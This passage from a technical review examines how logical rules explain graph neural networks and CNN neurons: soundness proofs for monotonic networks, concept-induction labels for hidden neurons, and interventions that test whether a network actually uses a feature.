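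The figures from Chlenski and colleagues do not apply to logical rules, because they come from comparing language models with one another, and a class expression has no log-odds. Deleting a fact either changes a class expression's answer or does not, so even an excellent rule would correlate imperfectly with a network whose output changes gradually. The method still works well for rules, though. An auditor who deletes one fact at a time, as in the e-bike example, can count how often the rule and the network both change their answer or both keep it. On the highest-scoring graph in the house experiment, deleting the B–D edges cut the network's output by more than half, but the faithful rule does not mention D, so its answer would have stayed the same.

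A surrogate can agree with a model on every measure and still omit a feature that the model relies on. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) therefore requires a faithful rule to meet two conditions. Its probabilities, accuracy and final answers must all be close to the model's on held-out data, and it must still match the model after the researchers disable the parts of the model that the rule does not include. If it no longer matches, the model was using something that the rule leaves out.

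That last check requires access to the model's internals, while deleting facts requires only running it. But deletion can produce inputs unlike any the model has seen, as Chlenski and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a molecule with one atom removed may be chemically impossible. Replacing the atom with one that gives a real compound takes longer, because someone has to know the chemistry, but it makes a change in the network's answer much easier to interpret.

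## Rules proved from a network's weights

Sampled cases can show that a rule is unsound but can't prove that it is sound, so a proof has to use the network's weights. For some GNNs, the proof then requires running the network only a few times.

Most of this work concerns knowledge graphs, where a network predicts missing facts. The rules are in Datalog, a language of clauses like those of ILP. Datalog has no negation, but here a rule can require two variables to stand for different individuals.

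### When new facts cannot remove a prediction

Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, describe one layer of a GNN as

x_v′ = σ(b + A x_v + Σ_r B_r Σ_u x_u).

The inner sum runs over the nodes u linked to v by relation r. The matrix A holds the weights for the node's own numbers, each B_r holds those for its neighbours' numbers, and b is a list of constants. The function σ never decreases and never returns a negative number. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. Each position in a node's list is called a channel. In the first and last lists, every channel stands for a class. An input channel is 1 if the records put the node in that class and 0 otherwise. The network predicts a class if the final number in its channel reaches a threshold.

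If A and all the B_r contain no negative numbers, the network is monotonic, meaning that adding facts never removes a prediction. A new fact either changes a 0 to a 1 in the input or adds a neighbour to a sum, and neither change can lower any number the network computes afterwards.

This makes it possible to check a rule on a few tiny datasets. Wherever the rule's body holds, the data contain a copy of it. If the network predicts the head from that copy alone, it also predicts the head when the data also contain other facts. Two variables can stand for the same individual, so the check has to cover each way of merging them.

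Take an invented network with one layer that labels bank accounts as suspect if

0.4 × (1 if the account is flagged) + 0.7 × (number of criminals it pays) ≥ 1.

| Body of the rule for suspect(X) | Lowest score on the test datasets | Sound? |
|---|---|---|
| flagged(X), pays(X, Y), criminal(Y) | 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1 | yes |
| pays(X, Y), criminal(Y) | 0.7 | no |
| pays(X, Y), criminal(Y), pays(X, Z), criminal(Z) | 0.7, when Y and Z are the same | no |
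| the same, with Y ≠ Z | 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 | yes |

For the first rule, one dataset has the facts flagged(a), pays(a, b) and criminal(b). The other treats X and Y as the same account, so its facts are flagged(a), pays(a, a) and criminal(a). The network scores both 1.1, so two runs prove the rule for every possible set of accounts. A rule with three variables needs at most five runs, and a rule with four needs at most 15. If a rule fails on a dataset, that dataset is a counterexample.

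The two sound rules, written as class expressions, are Flagged ⊓ ∃pays.Criminal and ≥2 pays.Criminal. Together they are also complete, because no other combination reaches the threshold.

*On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog* (Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues, 2023) proves that such an equivalent set of rules exists for every monotonic network that combines neighbours by sum or maximum, under mild conditions on σ. This is surprising for sums, because any number of neighbours can contribute to a sum while a rule has a fixed number of variables. The proof uses the fact that every non-zero contribution has a minimum size, so a limited number of neighbours is always enough to reach the threshold. In the example, the paper's formula divides the threshold by the smallest positive weight and rounds up, which gives ⌈1/0.4⌉ = 3, so counting beyond three neighbours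 can't change any answer. The rules can be computed in principle, but Tena Cucala and colleagues leave a practical procedure to later work.

### Networks with negative weights

Ordinary training produces both positive and negative weights, but some output channels may still behave monotonically. Morris and colleagues look for these by tracing which channels feed into which. They treat all input channels as safe, and call any later channel safe if all the weights feeding into it are non-negative and it takes nothing from an unsafe channel.

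In their example, a layer computes three channels from four earlier ones, the third of which is unsafe. The neighbour weights are all zero, so only the matrix A matters:

| New channel | Weight on 1 (safe) | Weight on 2 (safe) | Weight on 3 (unsafe) | Weight on 4 (safe) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | unsafe |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | safe |
| 3 | −8 | −1 | 0 | −2 | unsafe |

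The first channel has no negative weights, but it takes input from the unsafe channel. The second channel stays safe because it gives the unsafe channel a weight of zero.

This test is stricter than necessary, because the signs of two successive negative weights can cancel out. Suppose a hidden channel is h = ReLU(1 − x) and the output is ReLU(1 − h). Changing x from 0 to 1 lowers h from 1 to 0 and raises the output from 0 to 1. Morris and colleagues therefore also track which channels can only rise when facts are added ("increasing") and which can't change ("stable"). The soundness check works for both kinds.

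Unbounded channels are at the other extreme, and no Datalog rule is sound for them. Suppose the bank's network also subtracts 0.01 for every charity an account pays. A flagged account that pays one criminal and no charities scores 1.1. If it also pays eleven charities, it scores 0.99 and the network no longer classifies it as suspect, although the body of the first rule still holds. A rule with a longer body only raises the number of charities needed for a counterexample. Datalog cannot express "and pays no more than ten charities", so every rule for "suspect" has a counterexample.

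The general test for an output channel looks for a similar effect across several layers:

1. Choose some class labels, and one relation for each layer.
2. Pass the labels through the neighbour weights for those relations, layer by layer, replacing negative numbers with 0 after every layer except the last.
3. If the last number for the channel is negative, the channel is unbounded.

One builds a counterexample to a rule by attaching a chain of new nodes to the individual, then attaching many copies of a node with the chosen labels to the far end of the chain. With enough copies, their negative contribution outweighs all other contributions.

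A single negative path makes a channel unbounded. Morris and colleagues tried 1,000 random choices of labels and relations for each trained network. Even if each choice had only a 1% chance of revealing a negative path, the chance that 1,000 independent choices would all miss it is about 0.004%. So almost any network with many positive and many negative weights would probably fail this test, however well it had learned the patterns in its data.

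### What training produced

Morris and colleagues trained relational graph convolutional networks (R-GCNs), the type of network that EDGE tried to describe with class expressions. Their version sums neighbours' values instead of averaging them. For some datasets they used LogInfer, a tool that applies chosen rules to an existing knowledge graph and adds the consequences, so the right explanation is known, as with the planted houses. A typical planted rule is that R(x, y) implies S(x, y).

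On six datasets with planted rules of this kind, none of which used negation, the networks reached accuracies between 92.2% and 99.7%. Every output channel was unbounded, so no Datalog rule was sound, including the planted ones. The same was true on three standard benchmarks, where accuracy was 60.4% on NELLv1, 68.4% on FB237v1 and 94.0% on WN18RRv1.

One remedy is to set every negative weight to zero after each training step, which makes the whole network monotonic. Accuracy fell by 0.1 points on one of the six datasets and rose on the other five. Between 52% and 100% of the planted rules became sound.

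A monotonic network can't represent patterns with negation, such as "R(x, y) implies T(x, y) unless y has the relation S to something", because adding the S fact would have to remove the prediction T(x, y). For data with such patterns, Morris and colleagues tried a compromise that sets only the smallest weights to zero, whatever their sign. After each pass through the training data, they chose the lowest cut-off that made more than a given share of the output channels increasing or stable. The next table shows the results for a WordNet dataset with planted rules of both kinds and for two benchmarks. It counts only sound rules with a single condition.

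| Training | WordNet, mixed rules: accuracy | Sound rules | NELLv1: accuracy | Sound rules | WN18RRv1: accuracy | Sound rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 89.0% | 0 | 60.4% | 0 | 94.0% | 0 |
| More than 0% of channels | 79.5% | 5 | 61.2% | 0 | 94.5% | 0 |
| More than 25% | 71.1% | 10 | 67.4% | 6 | 94.1% | 3 |
| More than 50% | 69.6% | 36 | 71.5% | 9 | 95.2% | 3 |
| No negative weights | 66.9% | 31 | 91.9% | 26 | 95.2% | 7 |

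On the mixed data, the share of planted negation-free rules that were sound rose from 0% to 8%, 30% and finally 52%, while accuracy fell by 22 points. A second mixed dataset showed the same pattern, with accuracy falling from 83.3% to 62.7%.

Accuracy mostly rose on the benchmarks, but this is weak evidence that the restriction improves the networks. Morris and colleagues chose each network's threshold on validation data with few usable cases, so an unrestricted network may have done badly because its threshold was poor. The area under the precision-recall curve, which does not depend on the threshold, fell slightly as the restriction tightened, from 0.080 to 0.074 on NELLv1 and from 0.120 to 0.114 on WN18RRv1.

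The monotonic network for the mixed WordNet data has 3,042 sound rules with two conditions, but most are probably redundant, because adding a condition to a sound rule always gives another sound rule. On all five WordNet datasets with planted rules, the monotonic networks have between 97 and 100 two-condition rules for every one-condition rule.

### Scoring pairs of individuals

A GNN produces a list of numbers for each individual, but most missing facts in a knowledge graph are relations between two individuals. Many systems therefore use a scoring function to combine the two individuals' lists into one score per relation. Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau (2025), in *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions*, extended the soundness check to this design. The check works for functions that multiply and add the numbers, provided their weights are non-negative,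 but not for functions such as TransE that measure a distance between the lists, because raising a number can then lower the score.

They tested four scoring functions on networks that take maximums. For three of them, the restriction lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 points on data with planted rules and raised it on all three benchmarks. For the fourth, NAM, accuracy fell by 17 to 24 points on the planted data. NAM's results on NELLv1 also show that a large number of sound rules is not a sign of quality. Of the 980 possible rules with one condition, 970 were sound for the restricted NAM network, because it predicted nearly everything. Its recall was 100%, its precision 52% and its accuracy 53%.

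The design of a network can also force absurd rules on it before anyone looks at the weights. Suppose a monotonic network that takes maximums has learned

`grandparentOf(X, Y) :- parentOf(X, Z), parentOf(Z, Y).`

The network computes the lists for X and Y separately, so it can't check that X's child and Y's parent are the same person. If the rule is sound, a more general rule without this requirement must also be sound, such as

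`grandparentOf(X, Y) :- parentOf(X, Z1), parentOf(Z2, Y).`

By this rule, anyone with a child is a grandparent of anyone with a parent. DistMult, one of the three functions that performed well under the restriction, gives a relation between two people the same score in both directions. If a network with DistMult predicts that Ruth is Sam's mother, it must also predict that Sam is Ruth's mother.

For networks that take maximums, the work also identifies a finite set of rules that is equivalent to the whole network. This set can be enormous. For the WordNet experiments, which used 50 hidden channels, two layers and 11 relations, the theorem allows rules that link one individual to as many as 1,100 others. The experiments covered only rules with one or two conditions, so they produced sound rules but were not designed to produce complete sets.

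### Networks that average

In many GNNs, each node averages its neighbours' numbers. Morris and Horrocks studied such networks with non-negative weights, a restriction that does not guarantee monotonicity. For example, the network that flags accounts by majority has only non-negative weights, but an extra payment to an honest account can lower the average and remove a prediction.

This greatly limits which rules can be sound. Suppose ∃pays.Fraud ⊑ Suspect, "whoever pays a fraudster is suspect", is sound for an averaging network. Then it must hold even for an account that pays one fraudster and a million accounts about which nothing else is known. The average for this account is almost the same as if it paid only a single unknown account. Because the network's output changes smoothly and only has to reach the threshold, not exceed it, the network must also classify an account that pays a single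 unknown account as suspect. So ∃pays.⊤ ⊑ Suspect, "whoever pays anyone is suspect", is sound too.

Morris and Horrocks proved that any sound rule built from class names, "and", "or", "some" and "at least n" follows from sound rules whose only conditions are class names and expressions of the form ∃r.⊤ ("has the relation r to something"). One run of the network is enough to check each of these simpler rules. The test dataset has an individual with the required classes and one unknown neighbour, linked to it by all the required relations.

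The experiments used five networks of each kind, trained on seven datasets. LUBM describes a simulated university, and the network has to predict each individual's class. The first three WordNet datasets contain planted rules. The counts are averages and leave out rules that only add conditions to another sound rule.

| Dataset | Accuracy, any weights | Accuracy, non-negative weights | Sound rules with conditions | Sound rules with an empty body |
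|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUBM | 97.1% | 91.5% | 11.6 | 2 |
| WordNet, hierarchy rules | 99.5% | 99.8% | 22.6 | 0 |
| WordNet, symmetry rules | 99.4% | 100% | 0.4 | 0 |
| WordNet, mixed rules | 86.2% | 71.6% | 53.6 | 0 |
| FB237v1 | 68.7% | 71.8% | 136 | 29 |
| WN18RRv1 | 93.7% | 95.5% | 0 | 0 |
| NELLv1 | 75.2% | 93.4% | 1 | 0 |

The search covered rules of every length on the WordNet datasets, but only rules with up to four conditions on LUBM, two on NELLv1 and one on FB237v1.

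A rule with an empty body has no conditions, so the network predicts its conclusion for everything. On LUBM, one such rule was ⊤ ⊑ Publication, which makes every student, course and department a publication. On FB237v1, one rule made any two individuals siblings if the records linked them in any way. Test accuracy gave little sign of such rules. The restricted LUBM networks were still right on 91.5% of test cases, although their precision had fallen from 96.9% to 87.8%.

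Morris and Horrocks attribute the publication rule to the lack of incoming links to publications in LUBM. In their experiments, information travels along the links, so a publication receives nothing from its neighbours. With non-negative weights, an individual with no recorded class and no incoming links gets the lowest possible score. If the network classifies that individual as a publication, it must classify every other individual as one too. An unrestricted network could use negative weights to rule out individuals that have incoming links. The restriction to non-negative weights, which made the rule provable, is therefore probably part of the reason the network learned it.

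Other rules were wrong in less obvious ways. One LUBM network had learned the sensible rule that research assistants are graduate students, but also that all graduate students are research assistants. Another classified anyone who advises somebody as an associate professor.

The same method can explain single predictions. The researchers looked for a sound rule of the simple kind to cover each of the networks' 1,990 correct positive predictions on LUBM, and failed on only 22 on average. For those, they used a rule that describes everything within two steps of the individual and limits how many neighbours it may have. Such a rule exists for every prediction and is always sound, but it may apply to hardly any other individual. The rule for one university department had 1,914 conditions.

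### Inputs that never occur

A sound rule must hold on every possible dataset, including many that no bank or university will ever have. The rule "flagged and pays a criminal" is unsound for the network that subtracts 0.01 per charity, but it can fail only on accounts that pay more than ten charities. If the bank's records contain no such accounts, the rule has no exceptions there.

ALCQ can state this limit, so for the same network the following rule is sound:

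Flagged ⊓ ∃pays.Criminal ⊓ ≤10 pays.Charity ⊑ Suspect.

This rule needs the closed-world reading, which matches how the network treats the records. The 2024 result therefore excludes sound Datalog rules but not sound rules in a richer language. Morris and colleagues suggest logics with negation and weaker definitions of soundness as next steps.

Morris and colleagues trained their most accurate unrestricted network on a WordNet dataset. They had added an especially large number of consequences of simple rules to the dataset, to make the rules as easy as possible to learn. Most positive examples followed from those rules, and the network found 99.6% of the positives in the test set. The rules must therefore be good predictors of its "yes" answers on that data, even though none of them is sound. Morris and colleagues take the result as a reason to doubt accuracy as a measure, but it is at least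 as much a reason to report sampled fidelity alongside soundness.

In some cases the check covers inputs that the system cannot produce. To predict relations, both the 2024 and the averaging experiments turn each linked pair of individuals into a node. In this encoding, as Tena Cucala and colleagues describe it, the node for (a, b) has a special link to the node for (b, a). A network that has learned a symmetry rule, such as "if a is similar to b, then b is similar to a", can get the answer from that neighbour. The proof for averaging networks assumes that many other neighbours of the same kind could dilute the average, but a pair has only one reverse. The averaging networks scored 100% on the symmetry data with an average of only 0.4 sound rules, which Morris and Horrocks call especially concerning. The symmetry rules may well hold for these networks on every input that the encoding can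 produce.

The same doubt applies in principle to the unbounded channels, since the proof attaches chains of nodes that the encoding may not allow. It probably matters less there, because adding many facts about one individual gives its node many neighbours, and this affects every pair that includes the individual.

Unlikely inputs matter more to an audit when the people who control them have a reason to fool the model. Nobody designs a molecule to fool a toxicity model that is used only for research, so a rule that holds on realistic molecules may be enough. But a money launderer who learns that payments to charities lower the score can deliberately make an unusually large number of them, such as eleven. The search for negative paths would reveal this weakness, but testing the rule on fresh random cases from last year's accounts probably would not.

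An auditor also can't apply the remedies to a network already in use. Setting its negative weights to zero produces a different network, and rules proved for it may not hold for the original. The developer would have to train with the restriction from the start and accept any loss of accuracy. For an existing network with unbounded channels, the auditor can still use the search, which returns the labels and relations that lower a score. The auditor can use these to choose cases for testing a rule that looks faithful.

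## Logical descriptions of hidden neurons

A surrogate can match a network's answers without showing what happens inside the network, so some researchers use concept learners to describe single neurons. A neuron computes one number for each input, called its activation, and passes it to later layers. If auditors could tell from these numbers that a network had detected a crosswalk or a patch of bare soil, they could check whether it was detecting features it should ignore. Most of this work comes from Pascal Hitzler's group at Kansas State University, which calls the method concept induction.

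### From activations to a label

Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, studied a convolutional network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as kitchen, street and skyscraper. It was 86% accurate on validation images. They examined the 64 neurons in its last hidden layer, using photographs from ADE20K, a dataset that lists the objects in each image. The network did not receive these lists. For each neuron, the method has four steps:

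1. Run the network on 1,370 photographs and find the neuron's highest activation.
2. Take the photographs that reach at least 80% of this maximum as positive examples and those that reach at most 20% as negative ones. Leave out the rest.
3. Give both sets and the object lists to a concept learner, and keep its best expression as the neuron's label.
4. Search Google Images for the label and run the network on the results. The label counts as confirmed if at least 80% of these images activate the neuron.

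Neuron 1 had a maximum activation of 10.90, so its positive examples had activations of at least 8.72 and its negative examples had activations of at most 2.18. The learner produced the label "crosswalk" from these examples. Of 186 new crosswalk images, 165 (89%) activated the neuron, which confirmed the label. But 29% of the images found with other neurons' labels also activated it, including some found with "fire hydrant" and "road and car". Dalal and colleagues suspect that the neuron was responding to other parts of the road.

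### What ECII can express

These studies use ECII (Efficient Concept Induction from Individuals), a learner that Sarker and Hitzler published in 2019. *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, gives speed as the reason for not using DL-Learner. A single run of DL-Learner can take more than two hours, and this kind of analysis can require thousands of runs. ECII is 10 to 100 times faster.

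ECII's background knowledge is a hierarchy of about two million classes drawn from Wikipedia. A program links each photograph to the hierarchy by matching names in the photograph's object list exactly to class names, so "door" becomes the class Door. Nobody has to choose candidate labels by hand, but most of the classes can never appear in a useful label because the photographs connect to the hierarchy only through the listed objects.

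The hierarchy has classes and subclasses but no relations between objects, and the labels consist of one or two object names. The labels can't express "a lamp on a table", "at least three windows" or "a road without cars", even if that is exactly what a neuron responds to. They also leave out colour and shape. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* that DL-Learner could use richer descriptions of the images but does not scale to a task of this size.

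Even the simple labels can have a literal meaning that differs from the intended one. ECII's raw output includes expressions such as ∃imageContains.(Window ⊓ Floor), which literally describes an image that contains one thing that is both a window and a floor. The intended meaning, an image with a window and a floor, is written (∃imageContains.Window) ⊓ (∃imageContains.Floor).

ECII ranks expressions by coverage, the share of positive and negative examples that an expression classifies correctly. The label of every active neuron scored above 0.96, but this is weak evidence because few images come close to a neuron's maximum activation. With 10 positives and 990 negatives, a label that fits no image has a coverage of 0.99. For neuron 60, ECII proposed "paper towels and jar" with a coverage of 0.999, but none of the 87 new images activated the neuron. Dalal and colleagues suggest the F1 score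 as an alternative, which would penalise a label that misses the positives.

### What a confirmed label means

Fourteen of the 64 neurons never activated. Of the other 50, 20 had labels that passed the 80% test. Dalal and colleagues then ran a Mann–Whitney U test on held-out images. This test ranks all the images by activation and checks whether those for the label rank higher than chance would explain. Nineteen of the 20 labels passed at the 5% level, and "building" failed. The crosswalk neuron's activation averaged 4.17 on crosswalk images and 0.67 on the others.

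A label can pass this test even if it is only weakly related to how strongly the neuron activates on individual images. "Slope", the label of neuron 18, passed with a p-value of 0.02, but the test statistic implies that a random slope image activates the neuron more strongly than a random other image only about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

The 80% test is also weaker than it appears. According to the 2023 and 2024 papers, an image activates a neuron if it reaches 80% of the neuron's maximum, but their own figures rule this out. Of the 47 crosswalk images in the statistical test, 43 activated neuron 1. If all 43 had reached 8.72, the average would be at least

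43 × 8.72 / 47 = 7.98,

almost twice the reported 4.17. Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, list the same percentages for activations above zero, which fits the averages. A confirmed label therefore means only that at least 80% of the new images produce some activation, however small.

In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026) repeated the analysis with another dataset, SUN2012, and another architecture. They confirmed labels for 32 of 64 neurons, and 29 of these passed the statistical test. Five of the 32 fell below 80% on the held-back images. In *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?*, Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman (2026) retrained the network and confirmed 25 labels, 24 of them significant. Neuron 61 was still labelled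 "cars", but neuron 41's label changed from "pole and handrail" to "skyscraper". An auditor would therefore have to repeat the analysis whenever a developer retrains the network.

Six of the 32 labels in the first SUN2012 study were "snowy mountain", which is also one of the ten scenes the network has to recognise. The neurons with this label are in the last hidden layer, so they may simply add to the score for that scene. In that case, an auditor would learn little from the label beyond what is already clear from the network's answer.

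### One neuron, several labels

Dalal, Rayan and colleagues compared ECII's labels with those from two other methods. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP, a network trained on images and text, to choose labels from the 20,000 most common English words. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, received lists of the objects in the positive and negative images and proposed what distinguished the two groups.

| | Concept induction | CLIP-Dissect | GPT-4 |
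|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons with a confirmed label | 20 | 8 | 27 |
| Neurons whose label also passed the statistical test | 19 | 8 | 25 |
| Different confirmed labels | 19 | 5 | 14 |

Dalal and colleagues rate concept induction highest, partly because its labels are more varied. They count 19 different labels that passed both tests, compared with 12 for GPT-4, but their tables support a smaller lead of 18 to 14. The 19 include "building", which failed, and the 12 leave out GPT-4's two failed labels, which passed for other neurons. One of those failures also looks like a misprint, since a z-score of −2.4 corresponds to a p-value of 0.016, not the printed 0.164. GPT-4 was given far fewer negative examples than ECII, and current language models are much more capable, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the methods would perform against each other today.

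The same tables show that a neuron can have several confirmed labels. In each cell below, the first percentage is the share of the label's own images that activate the neuron. The second is the share for images of the same method's other labels.

| Neuron | Concept induction | CLIP-Dissect | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | crosswalk: 89%, 29% | restaurants: 32%, 34% | street scene: 92%, 30% |
| 18 | slope: 92%, 70% | dining: 93%, 74% | outdoor scenery: 92%, 74% |
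| 49 | footboard and chain: 89%, 67% | bedroom: 96%, 56% | bedroom: 96%, 36% |

For neuron 18, "slope", "dining" and "outdoor scenery" all passed both tests. The neuron responds to most images of any kind, so almost any label has a good chance of reaching 80%. Neuron 49 probably responds to bedrooms in general, and a footboard is part of a bed. For neuron 1, "crosswalk" and "street scene" fit about equally well. An auditor could try to tell them apart by testing the neuron on photographs of streets without crosswalks.

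### Reading a label backwards

An auditor who infers what is in an image from a neuron's activation needs to know how often the neuron activates without the labelled object. Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler measured this rate, which they call the error margin. Neuron 62, labelled "buffet", exceeded 20% of its maximum activation on 12.4% of the images without a buffet. They conclude that when the neuron passes this 20% threshold, the detection is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases.

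That conclusion does not follow, because the share of photographs without a buffet that activate the neuron is different from the share of activations that are wrong. Suppose 10 of 1,000 photographs show a buffet and all 10 activate the neuron. If 12.4% of the other 990 also activate it, that adds about 123 false detections, so 92% of the 133 detections are wrong. The error margin was also higher on photographs from ADE20K, at 25.8%.

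Groups of neurons are more specific than single neurons. Neuron 22, labelled "skyscraper", activates on 99% of skyscraper images and 55% of the others. Neurons 22, 54 and 63 activate together on 95% of skyscraper images and 29% of the others. Adding neuron 26 lowers these figures to 81% and 13%. With 64 neurons there are 2⁶⁴ possible groups, so Dalal and colleagues examined only neurons with related labels.

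A layer can also hold information that no single label captures. The label "dishcloth and toaster" failed for neuron 6 because only 16% of the new images activated the neuron. But when Dalal, Rayan and colleagues trained a separate classifier on the activations of all 64 neurons, it recognised toasters with 97% accuracy. The scene network may not use that information.

### Agricultural networks and their backgrounds

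In November 2026, Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi applied the method to networks that appear to rely on image backgrounds, in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*. An earlier study had tested plant classifiers on 20-by-20-pixel patches cut from the corners and centre of each photograph. Most patches showed little or none of the plant, but on WeedCrop, a two-class dataset, the classifiers still got 91% of the patches right.

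The new study covers five datasets, four architectures and three depths in each network. It replaces object names with measurements of each patch, such as edge strength or texture coarseness. The researchers divided the range of each measurement into intervals and made every interval a class. CELOE then searched for expressions that separate strongly activating patches from weakly activating ones. For example, an expression might require one texture measurement to lie between 0.105 and 0.150.

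CELOE learned from 70% of the patches, and the researchers tested its expressions on the rest. They tested each neuron with one family of measurements at a time, such as edges, and confirmed the pair if patches that fit the expression activated the neuron significantly more strongly than the others and Cliff's delta was at least 0.33. Cliff's delta is the chance that a random fitting patch activates the neuron more strongly than a random non-fitting one, minus the chance that it activates the neuron less strongly. A delta of 0.33 corresponds to odds of about two to one that the fitting patch has the higher activation.

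| Stage | Neuron-feature pairs |
|---|---|
| Examined | 105,000 |
| CELOE returned an expression | 77,027 |
| Tested on held-out patches | 48,013 |
| Confirmed | 13,164 |

The confirmed pairs are 27.4% of those tested but only 12.5% of those examined. Many examined pairs were never tested because CELOE found no useful expression for them. For one family of shape measurements, all 7,759 expressions it returned were ⊤, the class that contains everything.

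The average confirmation rate fell from 40.2% at middle layers to 26.9% further on and 12.0% at deep layers. Part of this decline comes from the choice of tests. The researchers asked a language model, Claude Sonnet, which families suited which layers, and tested only the combinations it recommended. Edge features and Gabor filters, which respond to stripes of particular widths and directions, had the highest rates (64.5% and 60.9%), but the researchers tested them only at middle layers. But the rate also fell within families tested at all three depths. For Tamura features, which measure properties such as coarseness, it fell from 55.2% to 46.6% and then 33.6%. Deep neurons may respond to combinations that these measurements can't describe, so a low rate there doesn't mean they ignore the background.

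### Why counting confirmed pairs can mislead an audit

If background reliance made more neurons easy to describe, the datasets with the highest patch accuracy should have the most confirmed pairs. They do not:

| Dataset | Patch accuracy above chance | Confirmed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| WeedCrop | 41.1 points | 29.0% |
| OpenSprayer | 20.2 points | 22.0% |
| Cassava | 13.6 points | 19.2% |
| Sugarcane | 7.8 points | 40.5% |
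| Oxford-102 Flowers | 0.7 points | 28.0% |

The share of confirmed pairs shows how well the available measurements describe the neurons, whether or not those neurons affect the answer. An auditor who used it to measure background reliance would rank Sugarcane as the worst case and Cassava as the best, although the Cassava networks did better than the Sugarcane networks on patches, relative to chance.

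A low share can also give false reassurance. The study left out colour histograms because Claude Sonnet recommended them only for early layers, which the researchers did not analyse. If a network recognised a disease by soil colour, the study might not have confirmed any pair that revealed it. Dalal and colleagues cite a model that reached 49% accuracy on a plant-disease dataset using only eight background pixels, where chance was 2.6%.

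Five datasets are too few to show that background reliance and confirmed pairs are unrelated, and the rates of confirmed pairs are not fully comparable across datasets. On WeedCrop, 1,641 of the 1,642 statistically significant pairs also met the Cliff's delta requirement, compared with only 2,164 of 6,046 on Cassava. This is probably because Cassava has more than seven times as many images, so even small differences become significant. The measure of background reliance is also imperfect, because class imbalance explained part of the high patch accuracy in the earlier study.

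Testing a network on patches is also simpler than labelling its neurons, and it directly shows whether the network can answer from the background alone. But success on a patch does not prove that the network relies on the background when the plant is visible. The networks received each tiny patch enlarged to the size of a full image, so their neurons may behave differently on whole photographs.

### From "responds to" to "uses"

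Suppose neuron 1 really does respond to crosswalks. The classifier uses crosswalks through this neuron only if the neuron's activation affects the answer. In the scene network, the 64 neurons feed directly into the output, so an auditor can calculate each one's effect. The score for scene c is

s_c = b_c + Σ w_{c,i} a_i,

where a_i is the activation of neuron i, w_{c,i} is its weight for that scene and b_c is a constant.

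If the neuron had weights of 0.50 for "street" and 0.45 for "highway" (invented values), an activation of 4.17 would add 2.09 to the score for "street" and 1.88 to the score for "highway", increasing the lead of "street" by only 0.21. If "street" led by 3 points, switching the neuron off would not change which of the two wins. The tests that confirm a label use only activations, so they would give the same result if all of the neuron's output weights were zero.

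To test neurons in earlier layers, the auditor has to switch them off and run the rest of the network. Switching off one neuron at a time can miss a feature that several neurons share, as the three skyscraper neurons may. Similarly, when Finzel and colleagues switched off the filters that their clauses mentioned, the network still recognised every teapot.

If switching a neuron off changes the answer, the classifier uses the neuron, but perhaps to detect something other than what its label describes. Neuron 1 might affect the answer because it responds to asphalt. To find out, the auditor also has to change the picture, for example by painting over the crosswalk and leaving the rest of the street unchanged.

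| Painting over the crosswalk | Switching off neuron 1 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| changes the answer | changes the answer | The network may use crosswalks through neuron 1. |
| changes the answer | no change | The network uses crosswalks, but other neurons can carry the information. |
| no change | changes the answer | The network uses neuron 1 for something else. |
| no change | no change | Neither decides the answer for this picture. |

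If both interventions change the answer, the auditor can also paint over the crosswalk, set neuron 1 back to its original activation and run the rest of the network. If the original answer returns, the neuron carries enough of the crosswalk's effect to determine the answer. The auditor should repeat this on many pictures, and also paint over other parts of the road to check that the editing itself does not cause the change.

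Other researchers have based methods on such interventions. *SUNY* (2023) treats a network's filters as possible causes of its confidence in a class, and measures how necessary and how sufficient they are. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, describe Goyal and colleagues' causal concept effect, which measures how much a concept changes a classifier's predictions. This measure relies on a generative model to produce the images, so its results depend on how realistic those images are.

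Generated images can also mislead because neurons may respond to them differently than to real photographs. Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to make counterparts of 793 test photographs from lists of the objects in them. Neurons whose confirmed label matched an object in the photograph responded more strongly to the real photograph in 66% of comparisons, and in 74% when the generator had also received the photograph. If the generated pictures do contain the listed objects, the neurons respond to something that their labels leave out.

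Sen Sarma and colleagues also report differences in 92% to 96% of comparisons, but for those they selected neurons that were already near their maximum on the real photograph. Activations that high would usually be lower on any other picture. The 66% and 74% do not depend on that selection, and they are enough to affect how an auditor should run a test. Comparing a real street with a generated street that has no crosswalk would mix the effect of the crosswalk with that of the generator. The auditor should generate both pictures, one with the crosswalk and one without, and keep them otherwise as similar as possible.

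## Whether people can read and check the rules

Demir and colleagues give a definition of "aunt" as an example of tDL's output. The definition contains a mistake, although tDL's F1 on the aunt problem is 1.000 on both fitted and held-out examples. A person can find the mistake by reading the formula, without any data. A main reason to prefer a logical definition to an opaque model is that people can check it this way, but few experiments have tested how well they do so.

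### A mistake in a rule with a perfect score

The mistake is in the second of the definition's three branches:

Female ⊓ ¬∃hasSibling.Father ⊓ ∃married.Brother.

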